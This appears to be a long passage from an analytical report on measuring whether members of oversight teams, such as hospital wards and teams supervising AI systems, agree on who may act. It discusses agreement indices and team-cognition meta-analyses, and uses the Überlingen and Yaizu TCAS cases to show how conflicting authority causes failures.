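
*r*wg = 1 − *s*² / *σ*²

Here *s*² is the variance of the team's ratings and *σ*² is the variance expected if members answered at random. If every point on a seven-point scale is equally likely, *σ*² is (7² − 1)/12, or 4. If four people answer 5, 6, 6 and 7, their ratings have a variance of 0.5, so *r*wg is 0.88.

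In *Methods for the Measurement of Consensual Beliefs Within Groups*, Conway and Schaller (1998) point out that researchers have no accepted way to choose the random pattern, so scores from studies that choose differently aren't comparable. They also recommend calculating the variance of a complete group by dividing by the number of members. Many spreadsheets divide by one fewer, which makes the result depend on team size. If half the members answer 2 and half answer 4, the spreadsheet variance is 1.33 in a team of four but 1.14 in a team of eight.

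The index gives meaningless results for named roles. Suppose the investigator numbers the bedside nurse 1, the charge nurse 2, the physician 3 and the informatics lead 4. The answers in B become 1, 1, 3 and 3, and *r*wg is 0.20. If the investigator swaps the numbers of the charge nurse and the physician, the answers become 1, 1, 2 and 2, and *r*wg rises to 0.80, although each person still names the same role. Roles have no natural order or distance between them, so the score should depend only on whether two people named the same role. Pairwise agreement, kappa and alpha for categories all meet this requirement.

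Some answers about authority have an order. A nurse who may decide alone has more authority than one who must consult someone, and a nurse who must consult has more than one who needs agreement. Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered answers that counts nearby answers as partial agreement. Using it can change the result greatly. In Zapf and colleagues' case study, four pathologists graded how fast tumour cells were multiplying on a ten-level scale. Alpha was 0.20 when the levels were treated as unrelated categories and 0.81 when they were treated as ordered.

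For permissions, the unordered version is the safer main score. An ordered score would treat "after consulting someone" and "only with someone else's agreement" as a small disagreement because they are adjacent on the scale, but only the second gives another person a veto. "Don't know" also can't be ranked against the other answers.

A correlation measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. Suppose a nurse and a physician rate how much say three roles have over alerts, from 1 to 7. The nurse answers 1, 3 and 5, and the physician answers 3, 5 and 7. Their correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give a role the same rating. A distance measure captures this disagreement by adding up the differences, here 2 + 2 + 2, and dividing by the largest possible total, 18. The result is 0.33, where zero would mean identical ratings. Correlation is suitable for checking whether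 people agree on which roles have more say than others, but a distance measure is better for checking whether they agree on how much say each role has.

Network measures are for beliefs about how things are connected. The Pathfinder program can turn each member's paired ratings into a network that keeps only the more direct links. The investigator then compares the members' networks. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* used a network-based algorithm on paired ratings.

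Other researchers report a "QAP correlation", named after the quadratic assignment procedure. Ross and Allen (2012) explain in *Examining the convergent validity of shared mental model measures* that its value is the same as that of an ordinary correlation. The procedure only tests whether the correlation could be due to chance. Ordinary tests assume that the ratings are independent, but these are not, because each concept appears in many pairs. The procedure instead shuffles the labels on one person's grid of ratings many times and counts how often the shuffled grid matches the other person's at least as well as the original did.

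Treating concept maps as networks could help investigators compare the escalation routes that overseers draw in them. For each pair of overseers, the investigator divides the number of arrows both drew by the number at least one of them drew. If the nurse draws two arrows and the physician draws the same two plus a third, they score 2/3.

### Three measures of the same eight concepts

In a 2012 paper in Behavior Research Methods, Sarah Ross and Natalie Allen tested whether measures of shared mental models are interchangeable, as researchers often assume. They had 96 pairs of psychology students play a flight-combat computer game. After a tutorial and practice, but before the final mission, each student answered three sets of questions without talking to their partner. All three sets used the same eight concepts, including finding the enemy, avoiding enemy fire and protecting the teammate.

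| Measure | What each student did | How Ross and Allen scored a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Concept map | Put the eight concepts in the order in which they occur in a mission | Number of neighbouring concepts that both partners placed in the same sequence, from 0 to 7 |
| Paired ratings | Rated how related the concepts in each pair were, from 1 to 7 | Correlation between the partners' ratings |
| Causal map | Rated how much each concept increases or decreases each other one, from −3 to +3 | Sum of the differences divided by the largest possible sum, 336 |

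Ross and Allen found little sign that the three measures captured the same thing. If they had, pairs who scored as similar on one should have scored as similar on the others. The strongest correlation, between paired ratings and causal maps, was −0.26, which means that one measure accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. The minus sign was expected, because one measure is a correlation, which is high when partners are similar, and the other is a distance, which is high when they differ. The concept map had no significant relationship with either.

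A repeat of the analysis used artificial pairs, matching every student with everyone except their real partner. Two people's answers can be similar even if they never worked together, so the measures should still have agreed. Across 18,240 such pairs, the correlation of paired ratings with causal maps was weaker still, at −0.16, and with concept maps it was 0.05. Both were statistically significant, but each student appears in 190 artificial pairs, so the sample contains far less information than 18,240 independent pairs would.

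Ross and Allen then swapped the formulas, applying the distance formula to the paired ratings and correlation to the causal maps. Applying both formulas to the same answers gave much more similar results than applying one formula to answers to different questions, so the results depended more on what the students were asked than on the formula.

The students probably understood the game, since only 12 of the 88 pairs with recorded results crashed their planes and scored nothing. The scores also varied enough for a correlation to appear. However, everyone completed the measures in the same order, with the tedious causal map last. Ross and Allen think this order may have inflated the correlations, but tired students may also have answered carelessly, which would have lowered them. The concept map also forced students to order actions that a pilot may do at the same time, such as watching for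 enemies and protecting a teammate.

The results come from beginners, and the concepts concerned flying, not authority. But other comparisons gave similar results. Resick, Murase and colleagues compared network measures with rankings and ratings of importance in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*. According to Ross and Allen, they found little evidence that these methods measured the same thing.

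Investigators who study authority should expect a similar problem. A different team could rank first depending on whether the question is "Who may override the alert?", "Who usually decides?" or "Who is responsible?" Investigators should choose the question that matches the failure they are studying, and should not compare scores from different questions.

### Weighting by stakes and by profession

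A plain mean gives every situation equal importance, although a dispute over a harmless alert matters less than one over a dangerous drug. The investigator can give each situation a weight *w*:

weighted agreement = (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Suppose the hospital weights each case by how serious a wrong decision would be, giving A a weight of one, B five and C two. The ward's agreement falls from 0.61 to 0.46. If the hospital instead gives A a weight of five and the others one each, agreement rises to 0.83. Since the choice of weights can make the same team look good or bad, the investigator should fix them before seeing any answers and also publish the unweighted score.

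The same weights can apply to gaps and overlaps. Giving B a weight of five raises the gap rate in the version with a gap from 0.33 to 5/8, or 0.63. But gaps and overlaps may need different weights, because the system's default affects which is more dangerous.

A mean can also hide a division between professions. Suppose three nurses and three doctors are asked who may override an alert. If all the nurses name the nurse and all the doctors name the doctor, 6 of the 15 pairs agree, a score of 0.40. The score is also 0.40 if two nurses and one doctor name the nurse, while one nurse and two doctors name the doctor.

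The investigator can tell the two teams apart by calculating agreement within and between professions. In the team divided by profession, all 6 same-profession pairs agree and none of the 9 mixed pairs do. In the other team, 2 of the 6 same-profession pairs and 4 of the 9 mixed pairs agree. The two teams probably need different remedies. In the divided team, nurses and doctors may have learned different rules in training, which managers will have to reconcile. In the other team, individuals may only need to be told the rule.

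Averaging ratings can completely hide such a division. Conway and Schaller imagine two groups of six people answering on a nine-point scale. Everyone in the first group answers 5, while three people in the second answer 1 and three answer 9, so both groups have a mean of 5. If the scale measured how much say nurses should have over alerts, a manager who saw only the mean would not know that half the second group wanted nurses to have almost none.

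### How much a small team's score can reveal

In a small team, one answer can change the result a lot. If one of the four people on the ward misreads situation A and names somebody else, agreement there drops from 1 to 0.50.

Having only a few situations adds further uncertainty. Statisticians often estimate it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the situations, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. With three situations there are only 27 equally likely draws. One is A three times, which gives an agreement of 1, and another is B three times, which gives 0.33. The middle 95 per cent of draws therefore runs from 0.33 to 1, so the ward's mean of 0.61 is weak evidence of how the ward would handle other alerts.

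Zapf and colleagues tested such intervals in simulations with 3, 5 or 10 raters and between 50 and 200 cases. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while the standard formula for kappa gave intervals that were too narrow. But a questionnaire about authority may have only a dozen situations, well below the minimum of 50 tested. The method also treats the situations as a random sample, but investigators usually choose them because they are difficult or dangerous, and the interval can't correct for that.

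The four people also can't represent the rest of the staff. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that Fleiss' kappa assumes the raters are randomly selected from a larger group, but an oversight team consists of particular people in particular roles. The score can be accurate for the day shift but wrong for the night shift, even if both have the same written rule.

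Missing answers distort some measures more than others. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, Krippendorff's alpha stayed accurate when half the answers were missing, while kappa was off by more than 20 per cent because calculating it meant dropping every case with an answer missing. However, they deleted answers at random. On a ward, the people who skip a question may be those least sure of the rule, in which case the remaining answers will overstate the team's agreement. Treating "don't know" as a missing answer will overstate it for the same reason.

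When some team members don't reply, the recorded gap rate is the highest it could be and the overlap rate is the lowest. If the physician didn't reply and nobody else claims a decision, the investigator will record a gap, but the physician may well believe that the decision is his. If one nurse claims the decision, the investigator will record no overlap, but the physician's answer could have revealed one.

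## Whether shared understanding predicts team performance

An agreement score can help an organisation only if low-scoring teams perform worse. The nearest evidence comes from more than a hundred studies in which psychologists compared team performance with shared mental models and related kinds of team knowledge. Teams whose members understand their work in similar ways tend to perform better. But the size of the link depends on how researchers measure similarity, and the results are least clear for simple agreement scores, the kind that a questionnaire about authority produces.

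### How the method of measurement changes the result

*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 23 studies of 1,511 groups, giving larger studies more weight. It examines two outcomes, team process, which is how members work together (such as by planning, coordinating and helping each other), and team performance, which is how well the team meets its goals.

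They corrected the correlations for random measurement error, which makes a relationship look weaker than it is. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. The average observed correlation between similarity and performance was 0.29. If both measures had a reliability of 0.88, the corrected correlation would be 0.29 / 0.88, or 0.33, which is the figure they report. A hospital using a real questionnaire would have to put up with its errors, so 0.29 is a better guide to what it would see.

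Even a correlation of 0.33 is a weak predictor of any single team's performance. If similarity and performance both follow a normal distribution, about 61 per cent of teams with above-average similarity also perform above average, compared with 39 per cent of the other teams.

The table gives the corrected correlations, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
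|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.22 (17) | 0.33 (19) |
| Paired ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Card sorting or concept mapping | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Any method scored with an agreement index | −0.06 (5) | 0.39 (3) |

The last row groups studies by how researchers scored the answers, so it overlaps with the rows above. Its agreement indices include the percentage of matching answers and the within-group agreement index for ratings.

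Teams whose members had a more similar understanding tended to perform better, whichever method researchers used to measure similarity. Similarity was also linked to better team process when researchers used paired ratings, card sorts or concept maps. The only other study to find this link was a small one that analysed what people said or wrote. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus think the link appears with those three methods because they record how people organise their knowledge, such as which actions they connect. A questionnaire records only how people answer each item.

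The five studies average −0.06, but their results differ widely. The interval runs from −0.64 to 0.52, so agreement may go with much better teamwork in some settings and much worse in others. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus call this a 90 per cent confidence interval, which would normally describe uncertainty about the average. But its limits equal the average plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations of the corrected correlations, so it describes how much results vary between settings. The interval for paired ratings, calculated the same way, runs from 0.27 to 0.27, which can't be the margin of error for six studies with 271 groups. They rely partly on these intervals to argue that the method matters, so their evidence is weaker than it looks.

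### Why this is a problem for measuring authority

In a questionnaire about who may override an alert, people answer fixed questions and the investigator counts how many answers match. Both features were associated with poor results. If such scores are unrelated to how people work together, they may not predict whether a nurse and a doctor will give contradictory orders.

Five studies are too few to rule the method out, though, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against drawing detailed conclusions about particular methods. The poor results for questionnaires and for agreement indices probably come from mostly the same studies, since each average is based on five studies, with 302 groups in one case and 320 in the other. It is therefore unclear whether the questions or the scoring caused the poor results.

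The questions may also have been too vague to guide anyone's behaviour. Two nurses can give a general statement about teamwork the same rating and still act differently when an alert sounds. If both say that the bedside nurse may withhold the fluids, they agree on a specific action. That agreement should be more informative, but researchers would have to test whether it predicts teamwork any better.

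Simple agreement scores have an average correlation of 0.39 with performance across three studies of 467 groups. Defenders of these scores can also cite this result, because an organisation cares more about whether harmful outputs take effect than about how smoothly its staff coordinate. But if agreement improves performance by helping people coordinate, it should be related to coordination too. The average correlations with performance and coordination may differ simply because they come from different sets of studies. Alternatively, a good manager may produce both agreement and good results, in which case persuading staff to agree would achieve little by itself.

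Counting matching answers doesn't record how team members think their roles connect, so an investigator can also collect concept maps of how an alert passes from one person to another. If similar maps predict good teamwork and matching answers don't, the investigator will know that the simple count is inadequate.

### Larger meta-analyses

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010) pooled 65 studies of 3,738 groups, covering both shared mental models and transactive memory, which is knowing who knows what. The corrected correlation with performance was 0.38. It was 0.44 when supervisors or team members judged performance and 0.31 for objective measures, such as the number of targets destroyed in a simulation. Judges may reward teams for appearing well coordinated, but objective results depend partly on things a team can't control. For oversight teams, 0.31 is the more relevant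 figure because whether a harmful output took effect is closer to an objective measure.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also checked whether team knowledge improves predictions of performance based on how attached members feel to the team and how well they work together. Those two factors explained 11.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and adding team knowledge raised this to 18.4 per cent. Shared understanding therefore isn't just a by-product of a friendly, well-coordinated team, although many other differences between teams could still explain the result.

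Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, updated the 2010 analysis with nearly twice as many studies. The correlation with performance was 0.35, close to the earlier figure. But transactive memory had predicted performance better than shared mental models in 2010 (0.44 versus 0.32), while in the update shared mental models were the better predictor (0.39 versus 0.29). Comparisons between measurement methods rest on far fewer studies and could easily reverse too.

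In the update, team performance had a correlation of 0.36 with knowledge about the team and 0.30 with knowledge about the task. Knowledge about the team includes members' roles and responsibilities, but these studies also include transactive memory, so the average mixes knowing who may decide with knowing who is the expert. In the 2010 analysis, the correlations for shared mental models alone were 0.27 for knowledge about the team and 0.31 for knowledge about the task. That difference was too small to show that either kind of knowledge matters more, and neither analysis gives a separate figure for beliefs about authority.

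### Formal leaders, shifts and outside help

In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) examined when team knowledge matters most. They used 107 studies of 7,778 teams and again found an average correlation of 0.35 with team performance. The 2017 performance figure came from 107 studies of 7,775 teams, so the two analyses almost certainly share most or all of their data, and the later one should not count as independent confirmation.

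Niler and colleagues expected shared understanding to matter less when something else organises the work. A formal leader, for instance, can settle disputes even if members understand their tasks differently. The correlation between shared understanding and performance was 0.35 in 74 studies of largely self-managing teams and 0.28 in 13 studies of teams with a clear formal leader. If this difference is real, agreement should matter more among engineers who supervise a coding agent as equals than among staff on a hospital ward with a strict hierarchy.

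The evidence for the difference is weak. The confidence interval for teams with a leader runs from 0.16 to 0.40, which includes the figure for self-managing teams. The difference also explained nothing further once Niler and colleagues accounted for how the original researchers had measured team knowledge. Their tables also contradict each other, since a later breakdown lists 30 results for self-managing teams and 59 for teams with a leader. If the main comparison has its labels swapped, the effect runs in the opposite direction.

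Niler and colleagues also assumed that members of a team with a formal leader know who has authority. A survey of overseers would need to check that assumption. UC Davis had a hierarchy and written protocols, but Melissa Beebe and her employer still gave different accounts of when a nurse could override a sepsis alert.

Shared understanding correlated less strongly with performance in teams whose members work at different times (0.22) than in teams that mostly worked at the same time (0.36), though the lower figure comes from only six studies. Niler and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because people on different shifts have fewer chances to talk. One explanation they offer is that these people rely on tools such as patient records and whiteboards. For an oversight team, a log entry recording who halted a system and who may restart it could matter more than what the next shift remembers.

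Shared understanding was more strongly related to performance in teams that depended heavily on outsiders (0.41 compared with 0.32). Many oversight teams depend on outsiders in this way. For example, a ward may need the software's supplier to correct a faulty alert.

### Simulated flight and air traffic control

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, 56 pairs of students completed paired ratings and flew a series of simulated combat missions. Pairs with more similar mental models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. After the researchers accounted for how well the partners worked together, similarity was no longer related to the pairs' effectiveness. This fits the idea that shared understanding helps people coordinate, which then improves results, but it doesn't prove it, because more capable students may have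 been better at both coordinating and flying the missions.

Agreement may also help teams benefit more from working together well. *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* reports that, among teams using a construction-planning program, working together well improved performance more when members had similar views of teamwork. On a ward, for example, a nurse may report a doubtful alert promptly, but this helps the patient only if the doctor understands that the nurse is waiting for a decision.

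Evidence from real workplaces is less encouraging. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models on safety*, measured two kinds of shared mental model among 306 air traffic controllers and compared the results with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither kind had a significant straight-line relationship with safety or efficiency.

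This null result deserves attention because the controllers were experienced professionals and the safety measure came from records instead of a supervisor's opinion. But the sample of 47 airports was small. In the larger 2010 meta-analysis, the average correlation between shared mental models and performance was 0.25 for action teams, which carry out urgent, closely coordinated work. If the true correlation with safety were also 0.25, a study of this size would miss it about 60 per cent of the time.

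Smith-Jentsch and colleagues found that the relationship between controllers' similarity on one of the two kinds of mental model and their airport's results depended on how similar they were on the other.

Mathieu and colleagues also found an interaction in a study of 422 controllers in 43 Navy tower teams. Teams whose members had similar views of the task were more effective. Similar views of the team had no significant relationship with effectiveness on their own, but the combination of the two was positively related to it. If beliefs about authority behave like other beliefs about the team, an investigator who measures them alone may find no relationship with effectiveness. Two overseers who agree that either may halt a coding agent still need a similar idea of which behaviour is dangerous enough to justify halting it.

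Shared knowledge of teammates may also affect whether people ask for help. In *Do familiar teammates request and accept more backup?*, Smith-Jentsch, Kraiger and colleagues (2009) concluded that controllers with shared mental models of one another were more likely to request and accept backup. Escalating an alert is similar, since one overseer has to ask and another has to respond. However, the study concerned what controllers knew about each other, not who had permission to decide.

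### Combat teams and anaesthesia

In the pooled results, the correlation between shared mental models and performance was 0.25 for action teams, 0.40 for teams that mainly make decisions, and 0.52 for project teams, but the project team figure comes from only three studies. These results do not support the idea that urgency makes shared models more valuable, although Lim and Klein describe why similar models might be especially useful in combat, where soldiers have little time to talk.

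Lim and Klein studied accuracy as well as similarity. In the larger 2010 meta-analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similarity had a correlation of 0.30 with performance across 28 studies, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.34 across 15. The difference is too small to show that accuracy predicts performance better.

In these studies, an accurate mental model usually means one that resembles an expert's, and experts can disagree about the best way to do a task. For beliefs about who may act, the standard is the organisation's rule. An overseer who gets the rule wrong may take an unauthorised action or fail to take an authorised one. Accuracy could therefore matter more for authority than it does in the pooled results, unless the rule is bad or nobody follows it.

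The effect of agreement may also depend on how closely people watch what is happening. Burtscher, Kolbe and colleagues (2011), cited by Niler and colleagues, studied simulated anaesthesia inductions, in which a team puts a patient to sleep before surgery, and found that team mental models and monitoring behaviour interacted to predict performance. An oversight team might show a similar pattern. Agreement about who may intervene would help less if people check less when they share the monitoring, as they did in Cymek's chemical plant experiment. Close monitoring might let a team discover a disagreement in time to settle it.

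### Disagreement in sales teams

A more recent study suggests that managers can limit the harm from disagreement. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Do inconsistent mental models impact performance?*, surveyed 312 people in the Chinese food industry, three from each of 104 sales teams. Participants ranked possible responses to situations such as a customer's complaint about quality. This method resembles asking overseers about concrete cases more closely than a general question about teamwork would.

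Teams with less consistent mental models did slightly worse at completing their assigned work (correlation −0.18) and rated themselves as slightly more innovative (0.14). The paper reports both results as statistically significant, but with 104 teams a correlation must reach about 0.19 in either direction to pass the usual two-sided test. The inconsistency score is also questionable because it combines differences between members' rankings with a measure of how strongly they felt they affected each other, and people can feel this equally strongly while disagreeing.

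Inconsistency went with worse results on assigned work when managers spent little time explaining rules and seldom solved problems with their staff, but not when they did both often. A supervisor who regularly discusses alerts with nurses might similarly resolve disagreements about authority before they affect a patient. An investigator who ignored the supervisor's role might find no relationship between agreement and failures, even if disagreement was dangerous on wards where the supervisor was absent.

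### What carries over to the oversight of AI

Most of this evidence is correlational, and Niler and colleagues point out that good performance may improve shared understanding as well as result from it. For example, nurses who have handled many alerts successfully may have learned both when an alert is wrong and who may override it. Their agreement would then reflect their experience. Measuring agreement could still help a manager identify teams at risk, but a clearer list of permissions would not give new nurses the same experience.

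Measuring beliefs before performance, as in the flight simulation, shows that the measured performance didn't cause the agreement, but both could still have a common cause, such as ability or experience. In the larger 2010 meta-analysis, the correlation with performance was 0.35 in experiments and 0.36 in other studies. Experiments don't necessarily rule out other causes, though, because they may change more than shared understanding. For example, training that teaches teammates about each other's jobs may also make them more skilled.

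Simulation scores also add up many ordinary actions, whereas the failures that matter most in oversight are rare, and a ward may go years without a serious one. Suppose teams average 0.5 oversight failures a year, and the underlying rate varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.25. If failures occur at random at each team's own rate, the number recorded in a year has a variance of 0.5 + 0.25², or 0.5625, and a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation between a team's underlying rate and its recorded failures is then only 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. If agreement had a correlation of −0.33 with the underlying rate, its correlation with one year's recorded failures would be about −0.11. A study could easily miss a relationship that weak, even though it reflects a real difference in risk.

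Rare failures may also require different behaviour from ordinary work. *Studying shared mental models in air traffic control*, from the Dutch aerospace institute NLR, describes the role of shared mental models during a system failure as ambiguous. They may improve coordination, but people who assess a situation in the same way may adapt less flexibly. This concern applies mainly to shared views of what is happening, and less to agreement about who may act.

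The largest uncertainty is whether findings about other kinds of knowledge apply to beliefs about authority. People use their knowledge of a task all the time, so if two nurses disagree about how to treat sepsis, the disagreement may affect every patient they share. A disagreement about who may override an alert may have no effect until one of them wants to override one. Agreement about authority could therefore be almost unrelated to a ward's average performance and still matter a great deal in those few cases. It could also matter very little if the nurses can quickly find a doctor to settle the question.

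## Whether disagreement about authority causes oversight failures

For disagreement about who may act to cause an oversight failure, four premises have to hold:

1. Stopping a harmful output often requires a person to act within a limited time.
2. Whether people act depends partly on whether they believe they may.
3. If overseers hold different beliefs about this, nobody may act, two people may act against each other, or someone may hesitate or act without permission.
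4. These responses let harmful outputs take effect, or disrupt good ones.

Disagreement about who may act on an output is dangerous when settling it takes longer than the output takes to do damage. A hiring model's scores may wait for days before anyone rejects an applicant, so a technician and a compliance officer have time to ask the head of personnel which of them may halt it. A coding agent, however, can delete a customer's records in minutes. Disagreement should therefore predict failures better for fast systems than for slow ones, and better at night, when the person who could settle the question may be asleep.

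Individual cases support the second premise. Melissa Beebe was sure a patient did not have sepsis, but she drew blood anyway because she believed she needed a doctor's approval to refuse. But permission alone is not enough. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary in which meaningful oversight also requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs and the practical ability to intervene.

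The third premise covers several kinds of failure, and each has at least one other possible cause.

| Failure | Beliefs about authority that could cause it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops a harmful output | Each overseer thinks the decision belongs to someone else | Nobody notices that the output is wrong |
| Somebody stops it too late | A nurse waits for permission she doesn't need | She is busy with another patient |
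| Two people give opposite instructions | Each thinks the decision is theirs alone | Neither knows that the other is acting |
| Somebody intervenes without permission | An engineer wrongly thinks he may halt the system | He knows he may not, but does it anyway |

An unauthorised intervention counts as an oversight failure even when it prevents harm. An engineer who halts an agent without permission may save a database, but the same engineer could later halt a system that is working properly.

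### The collision over Überlingen

An air accident in 2002 allows the argument to be tested in unusual detail. It involved no AI, but two crews had to decide within seconds whether an automated instruction took precedence over a human one. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs their actions from flight recorders, radio messages and radar data.

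Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft and issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The two devices coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

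| Seconds before the collision | On the Tupolev | On the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend as TCAS issues an advisory to climb | TCAS issues an advisory to descend, and the crew follows it |
| 33 | The copilot points out the advisory to climb | |
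| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues an advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS issues an advisory to climb faster, and the copilot points it out | |

All 71 people died. Judging by the recorded altitudes, the aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Under the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, which was at 34,890 feet when their paths crossed, would have passed about 1,100 feet below. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, which strongly supports the third and fourth premises.

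The Tupolev's crew, though, seems to have agreed among themselves about who was in charge. They had some reason to be confused, because the airline had listed the pilot in the left-hand seat as commander, while the aviation ministry had listed the instructor in the right-hand seat. In practice the instructor ordered the descent and the other pilot flew it. The copilot would normally have been second in command, but on this flight he had no official role and sat behind them. When he mentioned the advisory, the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked whether they should descend, and the controller's second call ended the discussion about four seconds after it began.

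The copilot was right, but the BFU found that he was not assertive enough to make the instructor reconsider, and that nobody doubted the instructor's authority over him. A questionnaire about who made the decisions in that cockpit would probably have shown high agreement, and this agreement helped a mistaken decision stand.

BFU gives three possible reasons for the instructor's choice but could not determine which applied. He may have trusted air traffic control too much to question it, doubted that an advisory entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction, or not known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft in the opposite direction. Only the second is clearly a belief about authority. The third is a gap in his knowledge of the equipment, which questions about who may decide would not have revealed.

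### What the manuals required

An investigator questioning the Tupolev's crew before the flight would have struggled to mark their answers right or wrong, because the documents then in force conflicted.

| Document | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Tupolev flight manual, on avoiding collisions | Keeping a lookout and correctly carrying out controllers' instructions come first, and TCAS is an additional aid |
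| The same manual, on using TCAS | Crews must not manoeuvre contrary to an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a controller's clearance unless they invoke emergency authority |
| Flight procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Pilots keep their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict |
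| ICAO's technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory |
| A 1998 leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities | If a controller's instruction and an advisory conflict, the pilot should follow the advisory |

The 1998 leaflet covered exactly this situation but had no legal force for either operator. The BFU described the rules as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" and counted this among the causes of the accident. With such rules, an investigator could not have scored the crew for accuracy on the most important question. Asking two managers that question separately, before asking any pilots, might have exposed the contradiction.

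Training didn't make up for it. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, but never with a controller giving the opposite instruction. The Tupolev's crew had learned about TCAS in the classroom and aboard an aircraft on the ground, because the airline had no simulator with TCAS.

### Controllers who noticed but could not act

At a neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe, an alarm warned of the conflict 128 seconds before the collision. The controllers there tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but technicians had switched off Zurich's main phone system for most of that time, and nobody answered when the calls got through. In theory, the Karlsruhe controllers could have broadcast a warning to the two aircraft on the international emergency frequency. According to BFU, they did not consider it because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible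 controller before acting outside their own area.

This is good evidence for the second premise, since people who could see a collision coming held back from an action they were not permitted to take. The BFU thought they were right to hold back. A broadcast would have confused everyone involved and very probably would not have prevented the collision. Nobody could establish whether either crew was listening on that frequency.

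The 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision is poor evidence that disagreement about authority causes oversight failures. The Karlsruhe and Zurich control centres agreed on who was in charge of the two aircraft, so an agreement score would have shown no problem. They lacked a workable rule for when the person in charge could not be reached.

The phone failure involved a different kind of gap. Zurich's manual required someone to tell neighbouring centres that the phones were off, but it did not assign the task to anyone, and nobody did it. Asking who must act, as well as who may act, could have revealed this before the work began.

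### The near miss over Japan

Seventeen months before Überlingen, the same combination of actions almost caused a much larger disaster. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing near Yaizu, Japan, when a controller told it to descend, just as TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The pilot followed the controller, while a DC-10 of the same airline followed its own TCAS advisory to descend. ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the vertical distance between them at the closest point as about 130 feet. The two aircraft carried 677 people, and 100 of them were hurt in the last-second manoeuvres.

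The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail and judged that descending would resolve the conflict. He also believed that the controller had taken the whole traffic situation into account, but a busy trainee controller had given an instruction to the wrong aircraft, as Fullbrook (2002) reported in Flight International. The pilot's mistake was at least partly about who had the better information. Who had the right to decide is a separate question, but people often assume that right belongs to whoever has the better information. For example, a nurse may defer to an alert because she assumes that the software has access to test results she hasn't seen.

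The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) shows that investigators had publicly described the 747's response by June 2001. Japan Airlines changed its procedures so that TCAS advisories took precedence. This could help its own pilots agree on the rule, but TCAS depends on the crews of both aircraft, who may work for different airlines and have trained in different countries. After the collision over Überlingen, Japanese investigators were still preparing to press ICAO for a clearer international rule. Teams that oversee AI could face the same difficulty if a hospital decides who may halt a system but the supplier's engineers, who can restart it remotely, follow a different rule.

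In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory even if a controller told them to do something else. ICAO later amended its provisions to make this clear. The current rule makes an exception when following the advisory would plainly endanger the aircraft, but seeing the other aircraft is no longer a reason to ignore it.

### Whether the clearer rule changed behaviour

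Pilots still often fail to do what the rule requires. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski describe using radar data to check responses to advisories in a study of nine million flight hours. They classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. In 58 per cent, the pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Responses were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third were still incorrect.

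Compliance with advisories to climb or descend was worse. According to FlightGlobal, it never exceeded 30 per cent, and up to 22 per cent of responses were in the opposite direction. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), covers the core of European airspace, where the rule is well established.

About half the pilots did not reach the required rate of climb or descent. A pilot who obeyed too gently could count as not complying, so these figures don't mean that most pilots reject the rule. The summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the study did not look into pilots' reasons. The study also can't show whether the clearer rule helped, because that would require comparable figures from before the change.

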